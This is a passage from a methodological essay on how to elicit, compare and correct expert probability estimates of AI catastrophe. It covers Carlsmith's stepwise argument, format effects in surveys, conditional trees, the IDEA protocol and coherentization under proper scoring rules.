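A direct estimate can also be higher than the product because it covers more kinds of catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain, for example, leaves out catastrophes from people misusing AI. The product is therefore a lower bound on the probability of an AI catastrophe of any kind, so an expert can consistently put that probability above the product, but putting it below breaks the subset rule.

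Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave both kinds of estimate. Eli Lifland's six answers multiply to 30%, and Lifland put existential catastrophe involving AI by any route at roughly 35–40%. Other routes could easily account for the difference. Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, while Kokotajlo's overall estimate of doom by 2070 was 65%. Other routes could account for this 21-point gap too, but so could step estimates that were too low.

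Power-seeking AI could also cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. In the comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith gives the examples of developers deploying a dangerous system by accident, or building one out of scientific curiosity when the incentives are weak. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases and doubts that they make up more than half the risk. If they made up half, the 5.1% estimate would rise to about 10%.

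### The dispute over long chains

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method has a more basic problem than a few missing routes, which is that people avoid extreme probabilities for each step because they want to seem reasonably uncertain. If every step gets about 50%, a chain of n steps gives about 1 in 2^n, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares suspects it reflects the number of steps more than the evidence about AI. Critics call this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

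Part of the complaint is that people don't revise the probability of each step enough to account for the earlier steps having happened. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds people respond incompetently to AI, and that each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance in those worlds and a 10% chance in the rest. Before any step has happened, each has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But once the first step has happened, the world is probably an incompetent one, so the probability of the second step should rise to 82%. After two steps, the probability of the third should be 89%. The correct product is 36.5%, almost three times as much.

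| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the earlier steps | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Given the earlier steps | 50% | 82% | 89% | 36.5% |

Soares got 77% from his own three-step version, with the steps at 85%, 95% and 95%, and 69% when he quickly filled in all six of Carlsmith's premises. He thinks both figures are too low. The eight-point difference is modest and comes from one person's off-the-cuff answers, but the version with more steps did give the lower figure, as he predicts.

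Carlsmith replies that some events do require several separate things to happen, such as someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Multiplying small probabilities is the right way to estimate the chance of such an event. If one underlying cause drives several steps, he thinks a good argument should make that cause its own premise. For AI, a fast jump in capabilities or general incompetence might be such a cause, though he sees little connection between how hard alignment is and when powerful AI arrives. I find this persuasive as advice on how to break an argument into steps, but it doesn't show that the people who assigned probabilities to the six premises made the necessary adjustments.

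An estimate built from steps can also depend on whether the steps argue for catastrophe or for safety. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts models like Carlsmith's, in which catastrophe requires every condition to hold, with models in which any one of several conditions is enough. Carlsmith also restated his argument as a case for safety, in which humanity avoids this catastrophe if any premise is false. Soares objects that this is the same chain of steps in reverse and cannot correct its bias. If each of the six steps has a probability near 50%, the chance of safety is still about 63 in 64.

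Soares prefers to compare the chain of steps to catastrophe with a chain of steps to survival. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and work on it competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%. Anyone who accepts that argument must assign a probability of at least 77.5% to humanity not surviving, so they can't also hold an overall estimate of 5%.

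Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. If survival were certain when all three held and had a 20% chance otherwise, the total probability of survival would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 20%, or 38%. The exercise is still useful because it makes the expert estimate the chance of survival when at least one condition fails.

Lifland worried that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture one AI system going wrong, when safety requires that nobody deploys a dangerous one. For example, if 50 developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%.

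The best argument for estimating in steps is that it shows where people disagree. In the *Draft report* comments, Carlsmith says he wanted readers to be able to disagree with specific premises, and warns that a single overall number can obscure how many things have to happen. His overall estimate is 5% and the superforecasters' is 1%, but those totals don't show which premises they disagree about. The superforecasters' May 2023 medians multiply to 42% for the first three premises, twice his 21%, and to 0.5% for the last three, about 49 times lower than his 24.7%. The largest difference is over whether high-impact failures would lead to disempowerment, and more debate about when powerful AI will arrive would do little to settle that. They also differ on the final premise (40% against his 95%), which is partly an ethical question about which futures count as catastrophic.

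### The 1.6% estimate in “Dissolving” AI Risk

Bates also ran a simulation on the survey answers, using a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. The geometric mean of the results, found by averaging their logarithms, was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from the averaged steps.

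The low figure comes mostly from the choice of average. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%. The probability of catastrophe is then the ordinary mean, 25.25%. The geometric mean is 5%, and anyone who sold bets on catastrophe at that price would expect to lose heavily. Around 5% of Bates's simulations put the risk at 50% or more. These alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the ordinary mean, so the chance of catastrophe cannot be 1.6% if the simulations stand for equally likely worlds.

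Bates warns that the method is very fragile if the steps are correlated. Picking each step's answer from a different person can pair a pessimist's first answer with an optimist's second, even if nobody holds that combination of views. This changes the spread of the results and their ordinary mean, but it has no systematic effect on the geometric mean. For the two experts, one of whom gave 90% for both steps and the other 10% for both, the geometric mean of the totals is 9% however their answers are paired. The ordinary mean is 41% if each expert's answers are kept together and 9% if they are mixed.

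The essay's case for looking at the whole distribution is stronger than its case for the headline number. A funder might plan differently for a world where the risk is almost certainly small than for one where it is probably large, and would pay to find out which it faces. Until then, the probability to use for a single decision about the overall risk is the ordinary mean of the distribution.

### Accuracy and conditional trees

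None of these comparisons shows whether the direct or the decomposed estimate is closer to the truth. The evidence on accuracy in the exchange over the *Draft report* is mostly personal experience. One commenter says that good forecasters often break questions into steps, though the longest chain the commenter recalled using had four. The commenter suggests this helps in geopolitics because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and the steps lower their estimates. If people were already underestimating an event, lowering their estimates would make them less accurate. A proper experiment would randomly assign forecasters to answer directly or in steps, on questions that resolve soon, and then score both groups. It would also have to account for the possibility that naming the parts of an event changes how likely people think it is.

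Conditional trees use steps for a different purpose, which is to find earlier events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and turned their suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or did not happen.

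A tree covers both the case where an event happens and the case where it doesn't, so it doesn't leave out routes to catastrophe as a single chain can. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a serious AI incident by 2030, and puts the chance of extinction at 20% if there is an incident and 4% if there isn't. By the rule of total probability, their overall estimate should be 2% + 3.6%, or 5.6%. If they had said 3% when asked directly, they would have a contradiction to resolve, because the overall estimate must lie between 4% and 20%.

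McCaslin and colleagues rated each question by how much its answer could be expected to change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The highest-rated question was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only eight forecasters and some of their answers were very quick. The ratings also measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which is not the same as how much they would learn about the real risk.

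Averaging causes trouble here as well. McCaslin and colleagues note that the probabilities in their diagram of the experts' views do not reproduce the average ratings, which they calculated person by person. A small example shows how a group tree can go wrong even when its members are coherent. Two people both put extinction at 10%:

| | Chance of the incident | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if not | Overall |
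|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 50% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Second person | 10% | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Average of each column | 30% | 35% | 5% | 10% |

The averaged branches give 30% × 35% + 70% × 5%, or 14%, although both people said 10%.

Trees also allow a check that a chain ending in extinction does not, because many of their events have deadlines well before 2100. McCaslin and colleagues propose going back to the forecasters as questions start to resolve in 2030 and checking whether they change their estimates by as much as they said they would.

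## Finding out why the numbers conflict, and asking again

A consistency check can show that estimates conflict but not why. The expert who gave 10% to an AI catastrophe through misuse, 15% to one through loss of control and 30% to one of any kind may have given the 30% by mistake, or in answer to a question in a different format. The expert may also have included accidents that fit neither route under "any kind". In that case all three numbers can stand, and the error is in the analyst's list of events. Adjusting the numbers arithmetically is clearly appropriate only if the expert gave the 30% by mistake.

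| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Response error | Rounding explains the conflict, or the expert withdraws a number on seeing it | Let the expert correct it, or repair it arithmetically |
| Question format | Random groups answer differently when the same event comes in different formats | Ask in both formats and report the gap |
| Different readings | Experts describe different events or assumptions when they explain their answers | Reword the question, or treat the answers as being about separate events |

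### Rounding, "fifty-fifty" and support theory

Rounding distorts small probabilities the most. Suppose an expert believes that three mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe have a 3% chance each, but answers only in multiples of five. Each route becomes 5%, for a total of 15%, while the overall risk of 9% becomes 10%. The answers conflict even though the expert's beliefs are consistent. An analyst should suspect rounding if every answer is a multiple of five and the conflict disappears when each answer is allowed to vary by 2.5 points.

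Some people write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, traced a surplus of 50% answers in surveys to this habit, and found that a numbered scale from 0 to 100% reduced the surplus. The habit distorts comparisons of direct and decomposed estimates. Someone who has no idea about any of six steps and writes 50% for each has a decomposed estimate of 1.6%, but would write 50% if asked directly. Clear instructions may help. The questionnaire in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, defines 50% as meaning that an event is as likely to happen as not.

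A third kind of response error is more systematic. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. If A and B are the only possibilities, then:

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing an event's parts reminds people of ways it could happen, so they usually give the parts a higher total probability than they give the event under a single description. In one experiment, Stanford undergraduates estimated the chance that a recent death was due to various causes. Their mean estimate for natural causes was 58%. For heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the means were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

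The formula always makes the probabilities of A and B add up to 100%, so an expert can pass the complement check and still fail the partition check. Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has 9, so the probability of catastrophe is 10%. If mentioning misuse and loss of control raises the support for catastrophe to 1.5, its probability rises to 1.5/10.5, or 14%. The same effect may help explain why the 2023 researchers gave a higher median when the question mentioned loss of control.

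The 10% figure isn't necessarily the better one. The list may have reminded the expert of a real danger, or it may have made familiar dangers more vivid without adding evidence. The analyst can ask which it was. An expert who says "I had forgotten about misuse" has a reason to raise the total, while one who can't name anything new probably has a reason to lower the parts.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

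The largest known effect of answer format in this field appeared among members of the public. Alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Karger and colleagues surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing ten example probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

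| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The two medians for AI differ by a factor of 600,000. No check within one format would have revealed this, because in both columns extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from any cause. AI's share of the total risk is also similar, at 40% and 50%. Dividing medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that people had a fairly stable sense of how the risks compare and almost none of their absolute size.

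The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The examples could have pulled answers down. One put a given baby's chance of becoming president at 1 in 10 million, so anyone who thought AI was less likely than that to end humanity had to give a lower probability. Percentages could also have pushed answers up, because the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. An experiment with four groups, using each format with and without the examples, would separate the two effects.

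Whether experts would shift as much is disputed. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts describes the worry that researchers unused to probabilities might say 5% when they mean 0.01% or far less. Grace and colleagues think that knowledge of AI and quantitative training may make their respondents less prone to this error. They also report that people who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability, whereas the worry implies they would give a lower one. This is weak evidence, because people who are already alarmed probably think about the subject more. Also, none of the respondents saw a 1-in-X question.

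The format could also affect experts much less than the public and still shift their answers a great deal. The tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 3% to extinction from AI by 2100. If the other format divided their answers by 1,000, a tiny effect compared with the public's, the median would be about 1 in 33,000. But the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so the percentage format doesn't stop practised forecasters from going below 1%. The tournament's organisers listed better methods for eliciting low probabilities among their research plans in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. The most useful test would randomly assign experts to the two formats.

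### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

A different change of format did change experts' answers, though by much less. For each AI milestone, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely AI was to reach it by given years, and asked the other half in what year the probability would reach given levels. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 34 years when the question fixed the years, and within 17 years when it fixed the probabilities.

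Those figures come from curves that the researchers fitted to the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any fitting, and the gap is just as wide.

| Format | Question | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | How many years until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90%? | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Fixed years | What is the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 10%, 30% and 50% |

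The chance of such machines within 20 years is therefore 50% in one format and 30% in the other. An analyst who multiplies this by a 10% chance of catastrophe if the machines arrive will get 5% or 3%, depending only on the format.

Researchers face the same choice whenever they forecast a quantity. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, distinguish asking for the probability of each range of values from asking directly for quantiles, such as the value with a 50% chance of being exceeded. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate for AI milestones, so they weight the two equally. That is reasonable, because both formats ask about the same event and differ only in how they measure belief. But researchers should report the two separate dates alongside the combined one, so that readers can see that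 the choice of format can double the predicted wait.

Each respondent answered in only one format, so the data cannot show who would have contradicted themselves, but a follow-up interview could. If someone says the 50% point is 20 years away, the interviewer can ask whether they would rather bet on the milestone arriving before that date or after it. A person who clearly prefers "after" doesn't believe the date they gave. Adamczewski notes that, given such large format effects, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree.

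### All tasks and all occupations

Respondents can also take two similar questions to mean different things. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and that they would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. Both questions specified unaided machines that work better and more cheaply than people, and both were about feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. By the subset rule, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

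The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they offer several possible explanations.

One difference is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This seems too small to account for the gap. Adamczewski recalculated the occupation forecast by the survey's own method and got a 20% chance by 2051. Suppose the two questions describe the same event, which has at least a 50% chance by 2051 if science continues. The overall chance can then be as low as 20% only if science has at most a 40% chance of continuing. A person whose beliefs matched both averages would therefore have to put the chance of major disruption by mid-century at 60% or more.

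Another possibility is that people think of physical work when they imagine occupations but not when they imagine tasks, though some of the survey's other answers count against this. Respondents also named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by scientific jobs with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. If people saw physical work as the main obstacle, more of them should have named builders or electricians.

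Question order may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then the occupation they thought would be automated last. Thinking about that last occupation just before answering could easily have led them to give a later date. Researchers could test this by leaving out the earlier questions for a random half of respondents. Some people may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction, because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which machines have already replaced everybody.

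Adamczewski recommends merging the answers into one forecast, which reaches 50% in 2073. He argues on practical grounds that readers will remember only one number anyway. Of seven papers he found that cited either date, six gave only the date for tasks and the seventh gave both. He also argues that anyone who refuses to merge the answers about tasks and occupations should also refuse to merge the answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions.

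His practical reason is good, but the comparison with formats holds only if respondents took both questions to mean the same thing. If order or wording alone caused the gap, a merged date is a fair summary of an unstable opinion. If some respondents gave dates for adoption, the survey measured two different events, and the merged date of 2073 estimates neither. If the assumption about science affected the answers, one date is conditional and the other is not, so the right way to connect them is with the rule of total probability and an explicit estimate of the chance of disruption.

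The choice matters for estimates of catastrophe because different dangers depend on different dates. An AI takeover might require only that capable systems exist, while mass unemployment requires employers to use them.

### A share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute first reported a 23% probability of rapid progress from the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025. The figure actually meant that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

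*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that the question had not asked for a probability. By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected its report and online announcement.

The predicted share is related to the probability, but converting one into the other takes two more numbers:

expected share = P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid + P(not rapid) × share choosing it if progress is not rapid

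Suppose a panelist expects 80% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 15% to choose it mistakenly if it isn't. If this panelist thinks rapid progress is 12% likely, the expected share of colleagues choosing "rapid" is 9.6% + 13.2%, or about 23%. The reported figure would be nearly twice the panelist's own probability. The two are sure to match only if every colleague is certain to choose correctly.

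The original report had also left out the words "best match". The panel had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario, so anyone expecting stagnation had to choose "slow". The critic thought even the slow scenario, with household robots that can load a dishwasher, was very ambitious. A co-author replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. People who disagree that much about the present will read the same scenario differently, so their forecasts are hard to compare.

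The author also defended the question on the grounds that people may still argue in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panel's votes and reward accurate predictions. That is a good reason to ask about the share, but not to ask only about it. Panelists could first give their own probability that each scenario will be the best match, then predict the vote. Comparing the two answers would also show who had misread the question, as at least one superforecaster later admitted doing. The author added that the panel includes tests of how much framing affects its answers, which could help settle the dispute about experts and formats.

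### Going back to the expert

When the analyst can reach the expert again, they should first ask the expert to describe the event in their own words, before pointing out the contradiction. People who know that two of their numbers conflict may redefine an event to make the numbers consistent. AI Impacts used a similar method to test its questions before the survey, asking trial respondents to say aloud what they thought each question meant.

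The analyst then shows the expert the conflicting answers and the value each would need if the others stayed fixed. In the example of misuse and loss of control, the two routes together give at most a 25% chance of catastrophe. To keep 30% for a catastrophe of any kind, the expert has to raise the probability of one of the routes or name another that accounts for at least five percentage points. The analyst should not suggest which number to change, and should keep the original answers because the expert may revise them more out of embarrassment than after further thought.

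The analyst can also get at the same belief by asking the expert how many times more likely one outcome is than another, then converting the ratios into probabilities. Suppose the outcomes are no AI catastrophe, a catastrophe mainly through misuse, and one mainly through loss of control. If the expert thinks loss of control is twice as likely as misuse, and no catastrophe is 17 times as likely as misuse, the probabilities are in the ratio 17 to 1 to 2. Dividing each number by the total of 20 gives 85%, 5% and 10%.

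These probabilities add up to 100% automatically, so their total doesn't show that the expert thought carefully. We can test that by asking the expert directly how many times as likely no catastrophe is as loss of control. The earlier answers imply 8.5 times, so an expert who says 40 has contradicted themselves.

*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites earlier research in which estimates derived from ratios had advantages over direct ones, but in its own experiment people were about equally overconfident with both methods. Ratios also make the overall risk estimate depend on one comparison, between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which the public's 1-in-X answers suggest is the one people find hardest.

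### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is one established procedure for groups of experts. Experts first research the question and answer alone, then discuss one another's answers and reasons, and finally give a second private estimate, which the organisers combine. Hemming and colleagues, who published a guide to the protocol in 2018, intended the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and let experts share evidence, without pushing anyone towards consensus. So it is well suited to finding out whether people with different numbers have the same event in mind.

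In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the protocol to estimate how much AI would help criminals attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. The researchers had divided the risk into factors such as the number of attackers, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per attack. The experts estimated each factor for AI systems of increasing ability, defined by the hardest test task each system could solve.

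Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Covering ten factors at five levels of ability would have required each expert to make 50 estimates and give a written reason for each, so to reduce the work, the researchers skipped factors that already had a probability of at least 85% without AI. Superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the approach should also suit other dangers, including loss of control, though they have tested it most extensively on cyberattacks.

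The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges. Such experts may still be right, but they arguably should give wider ranges if everyone has the same information. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts took their distance from the group into account and others hardly did.

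Two experts' answers looked odd. One estimated a factor at only a third of its baseline, the level without useful AI, which would mean that AI reduced that part of the risk. The researchers suspect that this expert ignored the baseline. The other gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability.

Neither answer has to be a mistake. The researchers also had a language model play several experts, and in other scenarios it too gave some values below the baseline, with the explanation that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. A constant estimate would make sense if an attacker's success at some stage didn't depend on AI. An automatic repair that forced every estimate to rise with AI ability would erase views like these. Only the expert's written reasons can show whether an estimate should be changed in this way.

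The simulated experts made one clearer error. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task, although their instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts' estimates implied a total risk that rose steadily with task difficulty. Murray and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the humans saw all the tasks together, which could have encouraged them to give higher estimates for harder tasks. If so, showing related questions side by side makes answers more coherent without making the experts better informed.

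*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still lists elicitation methods among the field's open questions, and the time they require is a large part of the difficulty. Two rounds of the cyber study's procedure take weeks or months of skilled people's time. In a survey with thousands of respondents, only a small sample could realistically go through anything similar. Someone working from the anonymised answers to the 2023 survey cannot go back to the respondents, and must either leave a contradiction in place or repair it by calculation.

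## Adjusting one person's numbers to the nearest consistent set

A survey respondent puts the probability of an AI catastrophe during the rest of this century at 8%, some other catastrophe at 9% and no catastrophe at 90%. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 107%. The survey is anonymous, so the analyst can't ask the respondent which answer to change and has to remove the extra seven percentage points by calculation.

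Coherentization replaces each of a person's answers q with a new probability p. The analyst chooses all the new probabilities together so that they obey the rules of probability and are as close as possible to the original answers. Pettigrew (2018) describes this idea as "minimal mutilation" in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*.

The method works because the coherent sets are convex, meaning that any mixture of two coherent sets is also coherent. With three exclusive outcomes, the coherent sets form a flat triangle, each corner of which represents certainty in one outcome, and the respondent's answers are a point off the triangle. The nearest coherent set depends on how distance is measured, but Hess and Levine prove that there is exactly one if the measure is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with no flat stretches) and at least one coherent set is a finite distance away.

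### Three measures of distance

Each measure gives a distance for a single answer, and the analyst adds these up over all the answers.

| Measure | Distance from answer q to new probability p |
|---|---|
| Squared distance | (p − q)² |
| Binary Kullback-Leibler divergence | p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) |
| Transposed binary divergence | q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) |

Squared distance is a sensible measure if you think the person's answers are a coherent set of probabilities plus random error, with the same typical size of error for every answer. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that, under this assumption, the nearest coherent set is also the one most likely to have produced the answers. The assumption is hard to believe for small probabilities, because it makes an answer of 0.5% as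 likely to be off by two percentage points as an answer of 50%.

If the true probability is p and the expert said q, the binary divergence is how much more surprise the expert should expect, on average, than if they had said p. Surprise here is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Squared distance is related to the Brier score in the same way.

The transpose swaps the roles of p and q. Hess and Levine show that it finds the most likely probabilities if each answer is a frequency from independent trials, such as 8 catastrophes in 100 comparable cases. Nobody has such a record for AI. Hess and Levine recommend the transpose for combining independent sources and the ordinary divergence for people correcting their own forecasts. The second use is closer to the situation here.

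Many analysts would divide each answer by 1.07. Pettigrew shows that this proportional rescaling also gives the nearest consistent set when distance is measured by a version of the divergence that counts surprise only at outcomes that happen.

| | AI catastrophe | Other catastrophe | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 8% | 9% | 90% |
| Squared distance | 5.7% | 6.7% | 87.7% |
| Binary divergence | 6.1% | 6.9% | 87.0% |
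| Transposed divergence | 6.3% | 7.1% | 86.6% |
| Proportional rescaling | 7.5% | 8.4% | 84.1% |

Minimizing squared distance subtracts 2.33 points from every answer, which is more than a quarter of the AI estimate but a small fraction of the 90%. Minimizing binary divergence multiplies each outcome's odds by 0.746, which lowers all three log-odds by 0.29. Rescaling takes almost six of the seven excess points from the 90%. All four results are coherent, but the highest AI estimate is about a third above the lowest.

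### When the AI risk is small

Now suppose the answers are 0.5%, 9% and 97.5%. They add up to 107% again.

| | AI catastrophe | Other catastrophe | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.5% | 9% | 97.5% |
| Squared distance | 0% | 5.75% | 94.25% |
| Binary divergence | 0.25% | 4.7% | 95.1% |
| Transposed divergence | 0.31% | 5.7% | 94.0% |
| Proportional rescaling | 0.47% | 8.4% | 91.1% |

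Subtracting 2.33 points from each answer would make the AI risk negative, so minimizing squared distance sets it to zero and takes the rest of the excess from the other two answers. The adjusted numbers then imply that the respondent believes an AI catastrophe is impossible. Yet the AI answer is the only one that cannot account for the whole excess, since cutting it to zero still leaves a total of 106.5%. Changing either the 9% to 2% or the 97.5% to 90.5% would alone make the set consistent and leave the AI risk at 0.5%.

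Binary divergence avoids the zero, because no finite shift in log-odds turns a positive probability into zero. But it still halves the AI risk to fix an error that must lie mostly elsewhere. For probabilities this small, the adjusted figure depends mostly on the choice of measure and the answers adjusted with it. This problem arises in practice, because the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was even lower. Binary divergence is the safer default for such answers, and the original number should appear beside the adjusted one.

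An answer of exactly 0% causes the opposite problem. It can never rise, because any positive replacement is infinitely far from it under binary divergence. *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments* (Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari, 2009) uses a related measure and defends leaving such answers alone because a person so certain may not want them adjusted. That is reasonable for someone who means zero, but a survey respondent may have rounded 0.3% down to 0.

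### What the theorem guarantees

The main argument for coherentization is the accuracy theorem mentioned at the start. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove that if distance is measured in the way that matches the scoring rule, the nearest coherent set is sure to score better than the original numbers, by at least the distance moved.

For the Brier score, the proof is a piece of geometry. Write each possible outcome as a list of ones and zeros, one for each event. The total Brier penalty is then the squared distance from the forecast to the list for the outcome that happened. All these lists are corners of the coherent set. At the nearest coherent point, the line back to the original answers and the line to any corner must meet at a right angle or wider, because otherwise a point slightly nearer that corner would have been closer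 to the original answers. Pythagoras' theorem, extended to wider angles, then gives:

original penalty ≥ adjusted penalty + squared distance moved

The same inequality holds for another proper scoring rule if the analyst replaces squared distance with the extra penalty that someone should expect from stating q when the probability is p. Predd and colleagues also prove that no other forecast can match or beat a coherent one in every outcome, so this argument gives no reason to change answers that are already coherent.

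In the opening case, the person gave 5% for extinction from AI and 10% for extinction through loss of control. The nearest consistent set, measured by squared distance, puts both at 7.5%. Each answer moves 2.5 percentage points, so the guaranteed gain is 2 × 0.025², or 0.00125. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

| Outcome | Change in penalty, extinction from AI | Change in penalty, loss of control | Total change |
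|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction from AI | +0.003125 | −0.004375 | −0.00125 |
| Extinction through loss of control | −0.046875 | +0.045625 | −0.00125 |
| Extinction from AI by another route | −0.046875 | −0.004375 | −0.05125 |

The total improves in every row, as promised. But if there is no extinction, the penalty on the first question more than doubles, from 0.0025 to 0.005625. That question asks for the headline number, the probability of extinction from AI, so the adjustment makes the headline number less accurate in the outcome this person considers most likely. The guarantee applies only to the answers as a whole, not to each one. Experiments are needed to show whether adjusted answers are more accurate in practice, and by how much.

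The guarantee also holds only for the chosen scoring rule. If an AI catastrophe happened, the respondent whose 0.5% became zero under squared distance would still have a lower total Brier penalty after the adjustment (1.892 instead of 1.949), because the lower probability of "none" would more than make up for the worse AI answer. But the logarithmic penalty would become infinite. *How to assess coherent beliefs* (2021), which studies corrections in a wider theory of belief, also stresses that the result depends on the scoring rule. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) recounts how mathematicians have since extended the theorem to scores that are not simple sums over questions, but the user still has to choose a score.

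### Protecting the better answers

Respondents rarely give every answer with the same care. A specialist may have spent a day on the AI question and ten seconds on the other two. The analyst can allow for this by weighting each answer's distance before adding the distances up. With squared distance on a partition, each answer's adjustment is inversely proportional to its weight.

Suppose the 8% for AI has a weight of 4 and the other two answers a weight of 1 each. The seven excess points then divide in the ratio 0.25 to 1 to 1, so AI loses 0.8 points and the others lose 3.1 each. The adjusted set is 7.2%, 5.9% and 86.9%. With equal weights, the AI risk was 5.7%. Giving an answer a weight of 4 is equivalent to counting it four times, or to assuming its typical error is half that of the other answers.

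The theorem still holds with weighting, because Predd and colleagues allow a different scoring rule for each event. But it now guarantees a better score only on a test that counts the AI question four times. On an ordinary Brier test, the total penalty would rise from 0.0245 to 0.0259 if no catastrophe happened.

Weights need a justification other than the probabilities themselves, such as a written rationale or the respondent's field. An analyst who picks the weights after seeing the results can get almost any figure for AI risk between 1% and 8%. Capotorti and colleagues suggest stating weights as ranges when they represent trust in a source, which at least shows how much the result depends on the weights.

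Sometimes an answer should stay fixed, for example if the 9% for other catastrophes comes from a long historical record that the analyst has no reason to doubt. *Efficient L1-based probability assessments correction* (Baioletti and Capotorti, 2015) describes a revision method that keeps a core of answers unchanged. Under squared distance, holding the 9% fixed gives 4.5% for AI and 86.5% for none. If no catastrophe happens, the Brier penalty rises from 0.0245 to 0.0284. No coherent set that keeps the 9% beats the original in every outcome, because the AI risk would have to be below 3.4% to improve the score when nothing happens and above 4.6% to improve it when an AI catastrophe does.

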